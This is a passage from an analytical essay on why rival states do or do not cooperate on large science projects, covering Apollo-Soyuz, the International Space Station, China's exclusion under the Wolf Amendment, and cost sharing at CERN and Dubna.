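He also reviewed about 15 possible projects, and his remarks on choosing a landing site explain why close competitors find it hard to share even scientific data. Both countries needed to know what the lunar surface was like. If one was far ahead, it would already have the information and would have little interest in a trade. If the two were level and the surface had some unexpected property, that property could determine the design of the landing craft and even the success of the mission, so either side might want to keep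 it secret. This reasoning is similar to Tucker's model of unequal partners.

An exchange of astronauts was one of the ideas Webb liked best. Each country would train one of the other's astronauts for a mission, and the two trainees would move through the stages at the same pace. If the Soviets showed the American less than they had promised at any stage, NASA could withdraw the American then. The United States would gain more than it gave away because the Soviet program was so secret. But Webb had heard that the idea might be politically premature.

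In the end he advised Johnson to make no new high-level proposal until the Soviet Union had more time, perhaps three months, to carry out what it had already agreed to. White House staff agreed.

### The cost of joining the hardware

By early 1964 NASA had placed nearly all of Apollo's major contracts, so a joint landing could save it little money. Many people had suggested putting an American spacecraft on a Soviet rocket. Webb replied that the builders of a rocket and its spacecraft need to know a great deal about each other's work, including the guidance system, and that nothing in past dealings suggested the Soviet side would share even a fraction of that information.

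Thomas Turner, an engineer at an American aircraft company, had tried to get around this in a plan published in *Life* magazine. The United States would launch its small lunar lander into Earth orbit, and the Soviet Union would launch a large spacecraft to meet it and carry it to the Moon. An American and a Soviet would go down to the surface together. Turner thought this required only common docking hardware and an agreement on communications. Webb called the idea ingenious but rejected it because neither country would have developed everything it needed to reach the Moon alone. If the Soviet Union broke its word after several years, Apollo would have no way to get there. The plan also wouldn't save much, since the United States wanted a large rocket anyway.

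Alton Frye, a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, came to a similar conclusion from public sources in *The proposal for a joint lunar expedition* (1964). He thought that truly integrating the two countries' hardware would probably delay a landing until well into the 1970s and cost more in the long run. He did think the Soviet Union could contribute flight experience, since its cosmonauts had spent 380 hours in space against slightly more than 50 for American astronauts, and ground stations that could track American spacecraft over Soviet territory. But American planners could not tell what else it had to offer, while Soviet engineers could learn a lot about American technology from the trade press. Frye also suggested that Moscow might use negotiations to slow Apollo while pressing ahead alone, although he doubted that it was making a serious effort to reach the Moon.

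Frye concluded that the offer had to be judged on political grounds. He was willing for the United States to trade some of the prestige of a lunar landing for a safer peace, especially if talks led to arms control in space. In his analysis, the saving from sharing (S) was small or negative, and only the political benefit (B) favored the project. B would have had to be enormous to justify the project during a race for prestige, with rocket guidance at stake.

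### What had changed by 1970

The biggest change was that the race had ended. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969, and the United States could not lose that achievement by working with the Soviet Union. Thomas Paine, who had succeeded Webb at NASA, concluded that the agency should "stop waving the Russian flag" and find other reasons for its programs. According to *The Partnership*, the official American history of the joint flight (Ezell and Ezell, 1978), Paine won Nixon's encouragement aboard the president's plane as they flew to meet the returning crew. Paine then wrote a series of letters to Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Soviet Academy.

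Crew safety was a shared need of the two programs. In 1964 Webb considered common docking hardware that would let either country rescue the other's crew, but decided that it would appeal to neither because docking and guidance techniques were too sensitive. The idea returned in 1970. In April an accident on Apollo 13 nearly killed three astronauts. RussianSpaceWeb notes that the Soviets could not have rescued them even with a spacecraft ready to launch, because the two countries' equipment and procedures were incompatible. In May Philip Handler, the president of the US National Academy of Sciences, visited Moscow and described the plot of *Marooned*, a recent American film in which a cosmonaut helps save a stranded astronaut. He recalled that his hosts were visibly shocked that Americans had made a Soviet flier the hero. When he suggested a common docking mechanism, they said they would have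 to ask higher authorities. By September Keldysh had agreed to talks.

Some officials in Washington had doubts. The Defense Department's representatives were the only members of the committee Nixon set up to study cooperation who did not favor more of it. Diplomats and intelligence officers warned the first NASA delegation to Moscow, in October 1970, that the Soviets would talk endlessly and then refuse.

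Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wanted a highly visible sign of détente, their policy of easing tensions with Moscow. According to Morgan's *Competition, Cooperation, and Compromise*, Kissinger instructed NASA's acting head, George Low, to propose an early docking mission in January 1971. NASA also stood to benefit, because a joint mission would keep its teams employed. It had no other crewed flights scheduled between the last visit to its Skylab station in 1974 and the first test of the Space Shuttle, then planned for 1978.

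Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed a space cooperation agreement in Moscow on May 24, 1972. It provided for a test mission in 1975 and for future spacecraft from both countries that could dock with each other. An Apollo spacecraft was originally going to visit a Soviet Salyut space station, but in April 1972 the Soviet side substituted a Soyuz, its standard crew spacecraft, saying that adding a second docking port to a Salyut would be expensive. Low wondered whether Moscow was also unwilling to offer a station when the United States had none to offer in return, but he thought the official reason was probably true.

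Docking in orbit is much easier than landing on the Moon, which may partly explain the different outcomes. Difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, because Webb had also turned down common docking hardware. The maturity of the spacecraft probably mattered too. Christopher Kraft, who directed NASA's center in Houston, wrote in his foreword to the official history that joint work would have been very difficult while the spacecraft were still being designed. By 1970 each country had a working spacecraft and could contribute it nearly whole. But so much had changed at once that comparing the two cases cannot show how much each change mattered.

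### Two halves of a docking system

Both countries had docked spacecraft with a probe and drogue, in which a rod on one craft enters a cone on the other. As the NASA designer Caldwell Johnson explained in Moscow in 1970, two craft cannot dock if both have probes or both have cones. He proposed an androgynous system, in which both craft carry the same gear and either can take the active role. Each craft had a ring with projecting guides that mesh with the guides on the opposite ring.

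At the next Moscow meeting on the subject, in late 1971, Johnson found that Vladimir Syromyatnikov, his Soviet counterpart, had been developing a version of the same concept. The Americans wanted four guides and hydraulic shock absorbers, while Syromyatnikov wanted three guides and electromechanical absorbers. The American system could leak and the Soviet one could jam, and each man had designed to avoid the failure he feared most. According to Ezell and Ezell, the engineers started from the Soviet design because Syromyatnikov's team had invested more in it, and they settled on three guides. They used the American pattern for the latches that first catch the other craft and the Soviet pattern for the hooks that then lock the two together. Each side could build its own kind of shock absorber as long as it absorbed the required force.

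*Apollo-Soyuz Test Project Docking System*, by Swan, an engineer at the company that built the American half, describes how a docking worked. The active craft extended its guide ring, while the passive craft kept its own retracted. When the two touched, three latches on the active ring caught the other craft and the shock absorbers took up the impact. The active craft then pulled its ring back until the main structures met. Eight hooks closed, and two rubber-like seals on each side pressed together to make the tunnel airtight.

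Only the surface where the two halves of the docking mechanism met had to be designed jointly. Engineers from both countries signed bilingual documents that fixed its dimensions, loads and materials. Four sheets of drawings, made together in Houston in the spring of 1972, were enough to define the basic shapes. Each country then designed its own motors, cables and electronics, and the finished halves looked quite different. When a fault later forced NASA to change its guide pins and sockets, the Soviet engineers accepted the change on the one condition that their own parts stayed the same.

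This arrangement dealt with both of Webb's main worries. There was little leakage, because an engineer needed to know the shape of the other side's ring but not how its spacecraft worked. Neither side depended much on the other, since either craft could carry out the docking without the other's active help and release itself in an emergency. Unlike ITER's members, who split single components among several countries, the docking engineers gave each country a complete unit to build and kept the interface between the units as simple as possible.

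Engineers still had to test the two halves of the docking system together. They tested small models in Moscow and full-sized systems in Houston, and before the flight they mated the flight units in Moscow. The spacecraft also had different atmospheres, so NASA built a docking module, an airlock that stayed attached to Apollo and let the crews adjust when moving between them.

### The budget, the teams and the flight

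Apollo-Soyuz did not save the United States money. NASA first estimated its cost at $267 million to $280 million. In February 1972 its managers set a limit of $250 million, which meant using an older Apollo spacecraft left over from the Moon program and spending only $10 million on experiments. Some members of Congress doubted that the science justified the price. Cost sharing, which later kept ITER's members together, was hardly a factor. The project had to be justified mainly by its political benefit, as Frye had said a joint Moon program would have to be.

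Glynn Lunney led the American side and Konstantin Bushuyev the Soviet side. Joint working groups under them handled docking, communications, life support and other subjects. Johnson had argued early on that the key designers needed to meet face to face often, with the authority to decide on the spot, because letters and occasional conferences would be too slow. Kraft estimated that about 100 Americans and no more than 200 Soviets ever dealt with each other directly. After three cosmonauts died returning from orbit in June 1971, the Soviet side told NASA, more frankly than before, that their cabin had lost its air.

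Ezell and Ezell argue that the fixed launch date of July 1975 protected the project from political delay, because building and testing hardware imposed its own schedule. They contrast it with the arms control talks of the same years, which had vaguer goals and no deadline. Their argument is reasonable, though it was also lucky that the project finished before détente collapsed.

Soyuz took off on July 15, 1975, with Alexei Leonov and Valeri Kubasov aboard. Thomas Stafford, Vance Brand and Deke Slayton followed in Apollo the same day. The spacecraft docked on July 17, and the crews visited each other. After separating, they docked again with Soyuz as the active craft. Each country's docking equipment worked as planned in both the active and passive roles.

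Critics in the United States said the flight gave away American technology. Kraft answered that nobody could build an Apollo by reading about it or visiting a factory, and that the hardware was out of date by the time it flew. He thought the Soviets could have learned, at most, how NASA managed large projects. The former astronauts Harrison Schmitt and Walter Cunningham debated this publicly in 1977. Schmitt thought the United States had learned about Soviet spaceflight without handing over any meaningful technology, and Cunningham thought "we were had!" Kraft had a project to defend, but he was right about the age of the equipment. The United States never flew an Apollo again, so whatever the Soviets learned about it was of little use against the next American spacecraft.

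### Why no program followed

Officials on both sides had expected more joint work. Kissinger planned to discuss it with the Soviet foreign minister in 1974, according to the National Security Archive's *US-Soviet Cooperation in Outer Space, Part 1* (2021). The Soviets were interested in a second Apollo-Soyuz flight in 1977, but NASA was unwilling to divert money from the Shuttle, as *Apollo-Soyuz II (1974)* (2023) recounts. The test mission had grown out of talks about making future spacecraft compatible, but it ended up displacing them. The Soviets promised an answer on future docking systems by June 1974, moved the date to September and then put it off indefinitely. Bushuyev said he did not have enough people to prepare one flight and plan the next.

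The most serious plan was for the Shuttle to visit a Salyut station. In May 1977 NASA and the Soviet Academy agreed to study the plan, which called for a first docking in 1981. The next year President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, worried that the flight would transfer technology to the Soviets, and the administration grew more concerned about Soviet treatment of dissidents and other human rights issues. By September 1978 NASA was calling the plan indefinitely postponed. Morgan dates its final collapse to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan let the 1972 agreement lapse in protest at Soviet pressure on Poland.

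The plan had stalled more than a year before the invasion of Afghanistan, so the invasion was not the only cause. The Shuttle was the newest American spacecraft, and a partner might learn something valuable from it, so both w and R were higher than they had been for a leftover Apollo. B was falling because American attitudes to détente had begun to sour in the winter of 1975-76, when the Soviet Union and Cuba intervened in Angola's civil war, and a president would have had to defend another handshake in orbit.

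Less visible work, such as the INTOR fusion workshop, lasted longer. Soviet satellites, including one launched in December 1983, kept carrying American biology experiments after the space agreement lapsed. Such projects attracted little attention, so leaders gained little by starting or stopping them.

Apollo-Soyuz left no joint institution, but its docking system survived. The United States stopped work on it in the late 1970s. Syromyatnikov continued, turning the guides inward to make the mechanism smaller and stronger for a planned Soviet shuttle. When the two countries began flying together again in the 1990s, they had a tested design to start from, and the International Space Station still uses a version of it.

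## The International Space Station

When President Ronald Reagan ordered NASA in 1984 to build a permanently crewed space station, the Soviet Union had been flying stations for 13 years. Reagan invited Canada, Japan and Western Europe to take part, left the Soviet Union out, and later named the station Freedom. Less than ten years after his order, the United States brought Russia into the program. Americans and Russians have lived together on the International Space Station (ISS) since November 2000, but the United States has kept China, another rival, out of the partnership.

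### Freedom's near-cancellation

NASA first estimated that Space Station Freedom would cost about $8 billion. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that by August 1992 NASA had spent about $10 billion of an expected total of more than $30 billion and had put nothing in orbit. Representative David Obey called Freedom "a flying pork machine" because NASA had placed contracts in a majority of congressional districts.

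When President Bill Clinton took office in 1993, some of his advisers wanted him to cancel Freedom. In March he ordered a redesign instead. Veggeberg's *President To Space Station* reports that NASA officials expected Congress to end the project unless the new design halved the cost of developing and deploying it. In June the House of Representatives voted 216 to 215 against an amendment to kill the station. George Brown, who chaired the House science committee, told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that he had expected a margin of about 20. The same week, the House voted to cancel the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator.

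A year later, with Russia in the program, the station survived a similar vote by 278 to 155. Comparing that 123-vote margin with the one-vote win of 1993, as supporters often do, exaggerates the change. The American Institute of Physics (AIP, 1994) compared it with another 1993 vote, which the station had won by 24, and credited the redesign and cost-cutting as well as the Russian agreement. Still, Russia's arrival clearly helped. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) argued in December 1993 that without the new foreign policy purpose, cancellation had been "just a matter of time".

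### Why the United States invited Russia

As late as July 1991, the United States rejected a Soviet proposal to dock the Space Shuttle with the Mir space station, reportedly because officials worried about technology transfer and national security. The United States agreed to a docking in June 1992, six months after the Soviet Union broke up. *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight* (Logsdon and Millar, 2001) attributes this change to a new fear, raised in American intelligence estimates, that impoverished Russian laboratories might sell their technology and that dictatorships might hire Russian experts on nuclear weapons and missiles.

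Washington had begun to worry about Russia's weakness, and Russia's strength was no longer its main concern. In the test for joining a project, the weight Washington gave to Russia's gains (w) fell, and the security benefit of working together (B) rose.

Roald Sagdeev had run the Soviet Union's main space science institute and advised Mikhail Gorbachev before moving to the University of Maryland. In 1993, he and a colleague argued that station work would bring Russia hard currency, preserve some of its prestige and draw engineers away from the military. Officials who favored cooperation used much the same arguments inside the government.

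In March 1993, the heads of the Russian Space Agency and of Energia, the company that built Russia's stations, wrote to NASA that merging the two countries' station programs could save "billions of dollars". Clinton also wanted a dramatic proposal for his first summit with President Boris Yeltsin, who was fighting attempts by the Russian parliament to remove him. At the summit in April, the two presidents agreed to work together in space. But officials in Washington disagreed about how central Russia's role should be, and a team of Russian engineers who had come to advise on the redesign went home frustrated in early May.

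### The sale of rocket engines to India

The biggest obstacle was a contract worth about $350 million for Glavkosmos, Russia's space trading company, to supply India with cryogenic rocket engines and teach it to make them. These engines burn extremely cold liquid fuel and launch heavy satellites very efficiently. The United States said the sale violated the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of export limits agreed by several governments, and in 1992 it imposed sanctions on the Russian and Indian organizations involved. Russia, which had not joined the regime, replied that the engines were not easy to adapt for weapons.

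Russia had a good engineering case. A military missile has to stand ready for long periods, which is difficult with extremely cold fuel because it boils away. The Week (2026), an Indian magazine, points out that no country has fielded a missile with a cryogenic engine. American officials probably cared more about making Russia accept the export rules in general.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal* reported at the time that the United States offered Russia a place in the station program and access to the commercial satellite launch market if it accepted the missile rules. When the talks stalled in June 1993, Russian Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin postponed a visit to Washington. In July Russia agreed to follow the rules and to deliver finished engines to India without the manufacturing technology. The speaker of the Russian parliament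 called the prospect of scrapping the contract with India "a national disgrace". Glavkosmos said it had already handed over about 80 percent of the technology, but an American diplomatic source said India could not complete the engines without the rest.

On September 2, Chernomyrdin and Vice President Al Gore signed agreements on missile exports, satellite launches and human spaceflight. The United States promised Russia $400 million for services connected with Mir and the early station. Yeltsin had reportedly asked for compensation for the lost Indian sale, and Washington had answered that the station and the launch market were sufficient compensation. Officially, the $400 million was not compensation, but it slightly exceeded the value of the Indian contract and probably served as the kind of side-payment Tucker describes in his model of rival partners. The existing station partners formally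 invited Russia to join on December 6, and Russia accepted ten days later.

India's government approved $108 million to develop its own engine and hoped to test it by the end of 1998, according to The Moscow Times' *India Boasts Capability*. India first flew one successfully in January 2014. The American pressure therefore seems to have delayed India by many years, but it did not prevent it from eventually acquiring the technology.

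### Whether the station kept engineers from selling missiles

In December 2000 Logsdon and Millar gathered experts on Russia and security to assess the results. NASA paid for the study but left its conclusions to the editors. Most participants thought the station had made the Russian space industry more careful about exports. One noted that hardly any of the major Russian contractors had been publicly accused of serious violations. Another noted that firms without Western contracts had often turned to riskier customers.

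This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the firms that won Western contracts were among Russia's best and might have found respectable customers anyway. A skeptical participant said that the station could employ only a small part of the Russian rocket community, and that basic missile technology was 50 years old and widely available. Another suspected that Russian officials had played up the danger of a brain drain to attract Western money. The participants mostly agreed that the effect was strong inside the space industry and faded quickly outside it.

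Congress was not satisfied either, and in 2000 it barred NASA from making extra payments to Russia for the station unless the president certified that Russia was working to stop the spread of missile and weapons technology to Iran. In 2005 Congress had to make an exception so that NASA could keep buying seats on Soyuz. The United States had expected the station to give it leverage over Russian exports, but once it needed Russian spacecraft it could hardly use that leverage.

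### What happened to the promised savings

In late 1993 NASA estimated that bringing in Russia would cut the remaining cost of finishing the station from $19.4 billion to $17.4 billion. Of that $2 billion saving, $1.6 billion was operating expenses that would no longer count toward the total, because NASA expected to complete the station 15 months sooner and they would fall after completion. NASA could build faster within a fixed annual budget only if Russian hardware freed up money elsewhere.

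The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found no such savings. According to GAO's *Space Station* (1994), Russia had agreed to supply less hardware than NASA had assumed, and working with Russia created new expenses.

| Effect of Russian participation, as estimated by GAO in 1994 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Cheaper Russian-built module and other savings | −0.5 |
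| Joint work on Mir, an extra solar array and other station costs | +0.9 |
| Contract with the Russian Space Agency | +0.4 |
| Two more Shuttle flights to assemble the station | +0.75 |
| Shuttle improvements and additional visits to Mir | +0.25 |
| Net effect | about +1.8 |

Part of the extra cost came from geography. A rocket cannot fly directly into an orbit whose tilt to the equator is smaller than the launch site's latitude. Russia's main launch site is much farther north than Florida, so NASA had to raise the planned tilt from 28.8 to 51.6 degrees. This cut the Shuttle's lifting capacity by about 13,000 pounds and shrank its daily launch window from 50 minutes to 5.

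NASA disputed some of GAO's figures. GAO charged the station $373 million for each extra Shuttle flight, a share of the whole Shuttle budget, while NASA counted only about $40 million for fuel and other expendable items. NASA's figure reduces the net cost increase to about $1.1 billion.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the joint station, which would hold six people instead of four and have about 50 percent more living and working space. It would also have 31 more kilowatts of electricity for experiments, although NASA expected Russia to receive 27 of them.

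Russia then ran short of money, and the Service Module, which was to provide early living quarters and steering, fell well behind schedule. GAO's *Space Station* (1999) put the cost of protecting the station against Russian failures at about $1.2 billion, including a substitute control module that NASA never had to launch. In 1998 NASA paid Russia $60 million to help it finish its hardware and received 4,000 hours of cosmonauts' research time in return. By August 1999 the estimated cost of developing the station had reached $24 billion to $26 billion. Russia was only partly to blame, since the main American contractor expected to overrun by $986 million and the budget for science facilities and operations had grown by $3.9 billion since 1994.

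For the United States, the saving from sharing (S) was probably negative in the 1990s. The largest practical return came later and had little to do with the original estimate. After the Shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, NASA grounded the fleet for more than two years, during which Russian spacecraft carried every crew and nearly all the supplies to the station. In 1993, FAS had warned of another Shuttle accident and argued for Russian participation for that reason.

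### How the American and Russian halves depend on each other

The partners came to depend on each other in steps. Shuttles docked with Mir nine times between 1995 and 1998, and seven American astronauts lived there. NASA learned how the Russians worked and saw their problems, including a dangerous fire in 1997. The new station began as a small set of American and Russian modules, and the other partners added theirs later. James Webb had recommended a similar progression in 1964, but he opposed any arrangement in which the United States relied on Soviet performance, and the station broke that rule completely.

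The station circles the Earth about 400 kilometers up, where thin air slows it and gradually lowers its orbit. NASA explains that the station's design makes Russia responsible for raising the orbit and avoiding debris, using engines on Russian modules and cargo ships. IEEE Spectrum's *What Happens If Russia Abandons the International Space Station?* estimates that without those boosts, the orbit would decay beyond recovery in a year or slightly more.

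American gyroscopes keep the station pointing the right way from day to day. They are heavy spinning wheels that turn the station when motors tilt them. The wheels can absorb only so much turning force before Russian thrusters have to fire so that the gyroscopes can reset. The United States also sends power from its large solar arrays to the Russian modules and provides communications through its relay satellites.

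The Apollo-Soyuz engineers had made each spacecraft able to leave without the other's help. The station's designers instead made the American and Russian sides largely dependent on each other, partly because this saved NASA from duplicating Russian systems. In the test's terms, they accepted a high D (the harm from depending on a partner) for both sides.

The relationship became less equal after NASA retired the Shuttle in 2011, because its astronauts could then reach the station only on Russia's Soyuz. The price of a seat rose from about $20 million in the late 2000s to eventually more than $80 million. This dependence ended in 2020, when SpaceX's Crew Dragon began carrying astronauts. American cargo ships have also raised the station's orbit several times since 2022, so NASA now depends on Russia less than its own description of the station's design suggests.

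### The 1998 agreement

Fifteen governments signed the station's governing treaty, the Intergovernmental Agreement, on January 29, 1998. The treaty gives the United States the lead role in managing the program. Each partner registers its own modules, keeps legal control over them and over its own crew members, and pays for its own part. Unlike ITER, the station has no central organization that owns it. The partners agree not to sue one another for most kinds of damage.

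The agreement also limits technology leakage. Partners must exchange the technical data that both sides consider necessary for the work, but no government has to transfer anything its own export laws forbid. Engineers therefore need to know how a foreign module connects and whether it is safe, but usually not how to build it.

Any partner may withdraw on one year's notice, so the treaty does little to hold the partnership together. The partners launched the first module in November 1998, more than two years before the treaty took effect. Russia's ratification and the treaty's entry into force both date to March 2001, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

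### Testing whether dependence protects a partnership

When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most contacts with the Russian government but exempted the station. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian deputy prime minister under American sanctions, suggested that the United States send its astronauts up by trampoline and announced that Russia would not keep the station going past 2020. Within a year, Russia's space agency had agreed to continue until 2024. The crisis strengthened the case in Washington for ending American reliance on Soyuz, and in September 2014 NASA awarded Boeing and SpaceX contracts to build crew spacecraft.

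Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a harder test of the partnership. Rogozin, by then head of the space agency Roscosmos, hinted that sanctions might lead Russia to pull out and let the station fall on another country (Carnegie Endowment, 2022). NASA replied that the new export controls still allowed civil space cooperation. Five weeks after the invasion began, an American astronaut came home on a Soyuz as planned. That July the two agencies agreed to exchange seats on each other's spacecraft, and in 2023 Russia committed to the station until 2028.

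Other space projects with Russia collapsed within weeks. The European Space Agency suspended ExoMars, a Mars mission that needed a Russian rocket and landing craft, even though its rover was nearly ready to launch. So dependence alone does not protect a joint project. The ExoMars rover was still on the ground, and Europe could store it and find new partners, though this would delay the mission by several years. Suddenly ending cooperation on the station would have endangered people and a working laboratory that neither the United States nor Russia could replace. Dependence seems to protect a project best when leaving would quickly destroy something both sides are using.

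The partners have kept extending the station's life. *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reported that Roscosmos had announced an agreement with the United States in July 2026 to operate the station through 2030, two years longer than previously planned. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, who was at the Russian launch site in Kazakhstan for a crew launch, said the talks also covered common technical standards for future stations. In October a Russian deputy prime minister said the partners were discussing an extension to 2032, according to Sputnik's *俄副总理：俄正在与伙伴国讨论国际空间站延期运行至2032年的问题* (2026). The cooperation has continued even though NASA no longer needs Russia to reach orbit, which suggests that the shared station matters more to it than NASA's reliance on Russian transport did.

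The aging station has also strained relations. The Russian Service Module has leaked air since 2019, and NASA and Roscosmos have disagreed about the problem.

Dependence on each other has kept Russia and the United States in the ISS, but neither country plans to build another station with the other. Russia intends to start launching its own station in 2028, and NASA wants to rent space on commercial ones. NASA has also hired SpaceX to build the craft that will push the ISS into the atmosphere over a remote part of the ocean, a job it once expected Russian cargo ships to do.

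### The exclusion of China

In 2011 Congress barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China. Frank Wolf, the Virginia congressman who wrote the measure, argued that the Chinese military ran the country's space program, that China would use joint work to steal technology, and that the United States should not reward a government that abused human rights. Congress has renewed the Wolf Amendment ever since. It allows exceptions if NASA certifies, after consulting the FBI, that an activity carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology and involves no officials implicated in human rights abuses.

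Russia had also spied on the United States, and its military had controlled its space program until 1992. The main difference was that Russia in 1993 was weak and getting weaker, while China in 2011 was rising quickly. Russia also had far more experience of long spaceflights than the United States did. China had flown only three crewed missions, so Washington expected to teach it more than it would learn in return. Grieco and Tucker both give reasons to expect a leading state to refuse a partner like China.

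China completed its own three-module station, Tiangong, in 2022. Space Daily's *China was effectively shut out of the International Space Station* (2026) attributes the station to the American ban and notes that Tiangong could become the only permanently crewed station after 2030 if no commercial replacement for the ISS is ready.

The dates do not support such a direct link. China set out a plan leading to a space station in 1992 and approved the station itself in September 2010, seven months before the amendment passed. In practice, China had been excluded before then, and a Chinese vice minister said in 2007 that his country hoped to join the ISS, so membership might have led China to build a smaller station or to build one later. But China joined ITER and still built powerful fusion machines of its own, so it probably would still have wanted Tiangong as a member of the ISS.

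The case that exclusion protected technology has a different weakness, which is that an American ban could not stop China from getting much of what it needed from Russia. One participant in Logsdon and Millar's workshop described China's crew spacecraft, Shenzhou, as "clearly an upgrade" of Soyuz and worried that other transfers were going unnoticed. The ban probably kept Chinese engineers from learning how NASA designs and manages large projects, but nobody outside the Chinese program can say how much that slowed them.

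Supporters of the amendment still want tighter rules. The Washington Examiner's June editorial *Stop letting China exploit NASA research* (2026) called for strict enforcement. A rule proposed by the White House budget office, due to take effect in December, would effectively extend the restriction to all federally funded research, according to *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), an account of Washington Post reporting by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. About 88 percent of the public comments the Post analyzed were negative.

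American scientists have faced some of the consequences. In 2024 China brought back the first samples from the far side of the Moon, and no other country has done so since. NASA-funded researchers had needed a special exemption even to apply for material from an earlier Chinese mission.

Exploration of the Moon has split into two programs. The United States leads Artemis, whose partners include Europe, Japan and Canada. Russia thought Artemis gave the United States too much control, and in 2021 it agreed to build a lunar research station with China instead. Both groups want to settle near the south pole, where there is probably ice they could turn into water, air and fuel. CNN's *This year could mark a space-race tipping point* (2026) reported in August that China planned a permanent settlement by 2040 and that NASA had promised an outpost of its own. Russia has kept some contact with both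 sides. The talks during Isaacman's July visit also covered possible lunar projects and emergency help between future national stations, according to 郝's *俄美制定联合计划 国际空间站运行拟于2030年底结束* (2026).

Excluding China probably neither led it to build its own station nor delayed that station much. The clearer effect was that the United States and China had no shared asset like the one that kept American and Russian engineers talking in 2022. Even routine safety messages between the two countries are rare. In October 2025, a NASA official said that China's space agency had just warned NASA of a possible satellite collision for the first time and had offered to move its own satellite.

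## Particle accelerators and the limits of cost sharing

The space station involved missile exports, prestige and crew safety as well as money, so it cannot show the effect of cost alone. Particle physics is a better test, because its machines cost billions of dollars and its findings have little direct military use. When a senator asked in 1993 how a giant new American accelerator would help national security, congressional auditors answered that it would bring no direct benefits, though later discoveries or spin-offs might be useful, according to AIP's *New GAO Report Examines SSC Cost and Benefits* (1993). If high cost were enough to make rivals cooperate, we would expect them to have built these machines jointly.

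### Why each machine costs more

An accelerator uses electric fields to push particles such as protons to nearly the speed of light, and magnets to steer them. In a collider, two beams meet head-on inside large detectors. The energy of a collision can turn into new particles, and heavier particles take more energy to make. Protons are made of smaller parts that share the energy, so only a fraction of it is useful. In *Risks and Benefits of Building the Superconducting Super Collider*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, Webre (1988) estimated that a machine with 40 trillion electronvolts of collision energy could explore phenomena only up to 3 or 4 trillion.

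Faster protons are also harder to bend. The radius of their path in meters is roughly E/(0.3 × B), where E is each proton's energy in billions of electronvolts (GeV) and B is the magnets' strength in tesla. The Superconducting Super Collider, planned for Texas, would have had 20,000 GeV protons and 6.8 tesla magnets. That gives a radius of almost 10 kilometers and a circle about 62 kilometers around. The planned ring was longer, at 87 kilometers, because bending magnets cannot fill all of it.

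*Pooling Brains to Study the Atom*, a press article from the early 1970s, gives a rule of thumb that an accelerator costs up to $2 million per GeV. The Super Collider would have cost up to $40 billion by that rule. The last estimate of its cost was about $11 billion, or $0.55 million per GeV, even after two decades of inflation. Engineers had greatly reduced the cost per GeV, but total costs still rose because physicists wanted much higher energies.

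### CERN and its counterpart at Dubna

After the Second World War, no Western European country could afford to keep up with American accelerators on its own, and many European physicists were leaving for the United States. Twelve states founded CERN, a shared laboratory in Geneva, in 1954. The British research council STFC (2022) still gives the original reason for belonging, that members get facilities beyond the reach of any one country for a fraction of the cost.

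CERN's founders also had political motives. *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World*, by Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto, describes how the American physicist Isidor Rabi promoted the idea of CERN at a UNESCO meeting in 1950. Rabi also endorsed a report on using science to contain communism in Europe. French communists attacked CERN as a scheme to put European talent at the service of the United States.

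CERN's founders left the word "Europe" out of the membership terms, so in principle socialist countries could join. A Soviet delegation informally suggested joining in 1955, but CERN had suspended the admission of new members. In Moscow, Boris Vannikov, a deputy minister responsible for nuclear weapons and energy, argued against membership. He said that paying for CERN's equipment would not guarantee the communist countries access to it if there were "possible complications". His objection was about D, the harm from depending on a partner. High costs led the socialist states, like CERN's members, to share an institution, and in March 1956 eleven of them founded their own Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow.

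CERN bases each member state's share of the budget on its net national income, averaged over three years. For 2026, CERN lists Germany at 20.4 percent, France at 13 percent (160 million Swiss francs) and Estonia at 0.17 percent (2 million francs), which implies a total of about 1.23 billion francs. ITER's members, by contrast, have fixed shares and contribute mostly components. CERN's managers have cash to spend, but members still watch how much of it returns to them in contracts. CERN calculates a "return coefficient", a state's share of supply contracts divided by its share of the budget. A state that pays 10 percent of the budget and wins 8 percent of the contracts scores 0.8, and CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* classes any score below 1 as "poorly balanced".

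### Exchanges at Serpukhov and Fermilab

CERN and Dubna began exchanging staff in 1960, when three Dubna physicists came to Geneva for six months. A more ambitious exchange followed at Serpukhov, south of Moscow, where the Soviet Union built an accelerator. In 1967 it reached a record 76 GeV, compared with 28 GeV for CERN's best machine. Western physicists wanted to use the Soviet machine, and Soviet physicists wanted Western instruments.

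France made the first deal with the Soviet Union, in 1966. It supplied a large particle detector called Mirabelle, and more than a hundred French researchers and their families settled in a "French village" near the accelerator. CERN signed its own agreement on July 4, 1967, and provided equipment to extract the beam from the ring and sort the particles. Mixed teams built and tested this equipment, and Soviet physicists had to go to CERN to learn how to operate it because written instructions were not enough. Physics Today's *CERN‐Serpukhov Collaboration Yields Data on Particle Yields* (1969) reported the first results and noted that this was the first time Western and Soviet scientists had worked on the same instrument with both groups supplying apparatus.

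Sharing equipment was more sensitive than sharing physics. Western governments limited exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, partly to stop Soviet engineers from copying what they received. CERN's 1968 shipment included 22 commercial components from six countries. The European governments agreed to send theirs, and the Swiss let CERN declare its own shipments. The United States blocked a laser and some similar items, so Serpukhov had to find substitutes. London and Washington quarreled seriously over British computers intended for Serpukhov.

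The United States also took longer to arrange its own exchange. Its negotiators insisted that each side provide equivalent specialists and information, and much of the work at its existing laboratories was classified. In November 1970 the two governments agreed on joint research at Serpukhov and at the new American laboratory near Chicago, later named Fermilab. Each side would send equipment and seven scientists to the other.

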